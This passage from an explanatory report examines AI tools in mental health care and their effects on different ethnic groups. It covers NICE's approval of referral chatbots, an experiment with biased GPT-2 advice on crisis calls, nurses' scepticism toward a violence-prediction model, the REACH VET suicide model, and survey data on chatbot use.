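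No independent team had replicated the result by December 2024, when Fleeman and colleagues searched the literature. They found only two peer-reviewed studies that compared such a tool with other ways of referring. Both were about Limbic Access, and developers of the product co-wrote the second, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*. Most of the Limbic data come from an older version of the chatbot. The maker of Wysa, a rival chatbot, told NICE that its tool had also raised referrals from Asian people, but it has not published the data.

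NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use two chatbots for three years while the companies collect more evidence. About 40% of Talking Therapies services already used one of them, Limbic Access. The guidance asks for evidence on the quality of the information collected, clinical decisions, time saved, users' feedback and costs, but its summary list does not include treatment outcomes by ethnic group.

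A chatbot can also leave people out. NICE's *Committee discussion* mentions people who lack a suitable device, speak English as an additional language, or fear for their privacy because they live with an abuser. The committee concluded that the chatbots are unlikely to put anyone at a disadvantage if services keep their other referral routes. That is reasonable as long as therapists can treat the extra patients who join the queue online. Otherwise, people who refer themselves by phone may wait longer.

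### Advice worded as an instruction or a description

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's bias carries over into people's decisions. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or African American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

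Some participants got no advice. The others got advice from a biased or an unbiased version of the language model GPT-2. The biased version recommended the police much more often for African American and Muslim men, after training on only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice was worded either as an instruction, telling participants that the model recommended calling the police, or as a description, saying that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

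The table shows the odds of calling the police for African American men compared with white men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinicians, African American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
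| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. Clinical training gave little protection against these instructions. Comparing the two wordings directly shows a clear difference for Muslim men. For African American men, a rough calculation from the published intervals shows a clear difference only when clinicians and non-experts are combined.

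The evidence on how closely people followed the advice is more conclusive. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model recommended it as when it did not. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, the odds ratio was 0.87, which is compatible with no effect.

Wording advice as a description rather than an instruction also weakens good advice. With the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, and a description by 1.57. A clinic that uses descriptions therefore gains some protection against a biased model but loses some of the benefit of an accurate one. If the model recognizes illness in a neglected group better than the clinic's staff do, patients in that group lose some of that benefit.

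The participants without advice showed no bias, but this is weak evidence that clinicians have none. The summaries stated race outright, which may have made participants more cautious. Adam and colleagues suggest that a name, voice or photograph might have produced different results. Unlike the participants, real staff also work under time pressure and see the patient.

### How Dutch nurses treated a violence score

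Nurses in a Dutch pilot were much less willing to follow an algorithm. *Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024) studied two acute psychiatric clinics that tested a model for predicting inpatient violence. The nurses already used a short checklist of warning signs. When they saw one of these signs, they looked for other explanations before acting, because isolating or sedating a patient who was not dangerous would amount to punishment.

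The model was meant to flag patients before nurses noticed any warning signs, so they had nothing to investigate. The nurses' only response to its scores was to question them. In these clinics, a model's warnings might therefore have had little effect on who was isolated or sedated, whether they were accurate or more often false for one group.

The results may differ from those of the crisis-line experiment because the nurses could watch the patient and had to deal with the consequences, while the experiment's participants had a short written summary. But the pilot does not show that nurses' doubt protects every group equally. In Toronto, nurses' own ratings produced more false alarms for patients who arrived with the police, and the Dutch study did not compare isolation or sedation between groups.

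### Suicide prevention for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs began using REACH VET nationwide in 2017. Each month, a model uses health records to estimate every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and the program flags the 0.1% with the highest risk. It flagged about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, a coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may draw up a safety plan.

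A REACH VET flag leads to an offer of help, so a false alarm does less harm than one on a psychiatric ward. That matters because nearly every flag is a false alarm. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that about one in 2,000 flagged patients died by suicide, and that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths. The 1.9% it caught is about 19 times what flagging the same share of patients (0.1%) at random would catch.

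For veterans involved with the criminal legal system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among the department's patients, the model missed 82.4%. This lower figure partly results from the cutoff, which gives fewer places to groups with a lower average risk, even if the model ranks their members accurately.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model called REACH VET to identify veterans at risk of suicide. In 2024, the Fuller Project, a news organization that reports on women, revealed that the model counted being white, and being a divorced or widowed man, as signs of higher risk. It left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. The department's revised model, REACH VET 2.0, added these two factors.

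The new factors should help the model identify the women at highest risk. But the cutoff fixes the number of places, so every woman who moves into the top 0.1% displaces another patient. Male veterans also die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so an accurate model could still flag mostly men. A department that wanted to reach more women could set a separate threshold for them, but that would bring legal and practical difficulties.

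The original model's use of race is harder to judge. White veterans have a higher recorded suicide rate than Black veterans, but the records may miss some Black veterans' suicides. Either way, the model ranked a Black veteran below a white veteran whose record was otherwise the same, so the Black veteran may not have received a call from a clinician.

### Who uses chatbots for mental health

People also use chatbots without a clinic's involvement. In a poll by KFF (2026), 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among white adults, according to EMARKETER's *Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely to use AI*. Use is more common among people in distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which almost half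 of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to it for help.

In *WIB Report*, Gore (December 2026) links Black Americans' use of AI for mental health to gaps in access to care, and says they also fear racial bias in the technology. Gore writes that about 4 in 10 Black adults in the survey used AI for mental health advice, and that many doubted it understood Black experiences. KFF's figure for use is about half that, at 21%. Word In Black, which published the survey, appears to have recruited people through an open invitation, published in St. Louis American's *AI and mental health*. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so KFF's figure is the better estimate for Black adults in general.

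People use chatbots for quick advice as well as for lack of access to care. Most respondents to a poll described in Word In Black's *The algorithm may not see you* (2026) wanted immediate advice about their health, while a smaller share, especially among younger adults, had trouble affording or finding care. Using chatbots does not imply trusting them, either. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, and 17% said they do more to help. The Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, found that Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group to lean positive on any of its questions about chatbot support.

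RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Most of those who had asked had not told anyone. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) adds that Black users were more likely than others to seek this advice at least monthly. But only 95 of the 1,009 young people surveyed were Black, so if about a fifth of them used chatbots this way, the finding rests on around 20 people.

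English teenagers seem to use chatbots for mental health support much less than the Americans surveyed. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students did so, and that nearly all of those who did also sought help elsewhere. The two figures are not directly comparable because the American survey included older people and asked about everyday feelings as well as mental health.

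Higher chatbot use among Black and Hispanic Americans could narrow the gap in care if chatbots give good advice and encourage people to see a clinician when they need one. It could widen the gap if chatbots replace treatment, or if their answers get worse when users mention their race, as some audits of language models suggest. Health records don't include these conversations or unanswered calls to therapists.

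### Few studies measure outcomes by group

Few studies follow patients long enough to see whether they get better, and even fewer report the results by group. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a 2025 review of language models in mental health care, found only two studies that included diagnosed patients in their evaluation. It adds that several studies of depression prediction did not distinguish between men and women, or between people of different ages or cultural backgrounds.

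*A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that patients who referred themselves through Limbic Access waited less, dropped out less often and recovered more often than other patients. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because patients chose how to refer themselves, and those who complete a long questionnaire online may be more motivated or less ill.

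A randomized trial avoids that problem, but the one in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* was too small to compare groups. It offered the Wysa chatbot to people on a London waiting list for talking therapy. Of 625 people invited, 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points on average with the chatbot and 2.59 without it.

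Testing whether a tool helps one group more than another takes far more patients than testing whether it works at all. A trial needs about 780 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 50% to 60%. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups in how much the tool helps, it needs about 3,100, half from each group.
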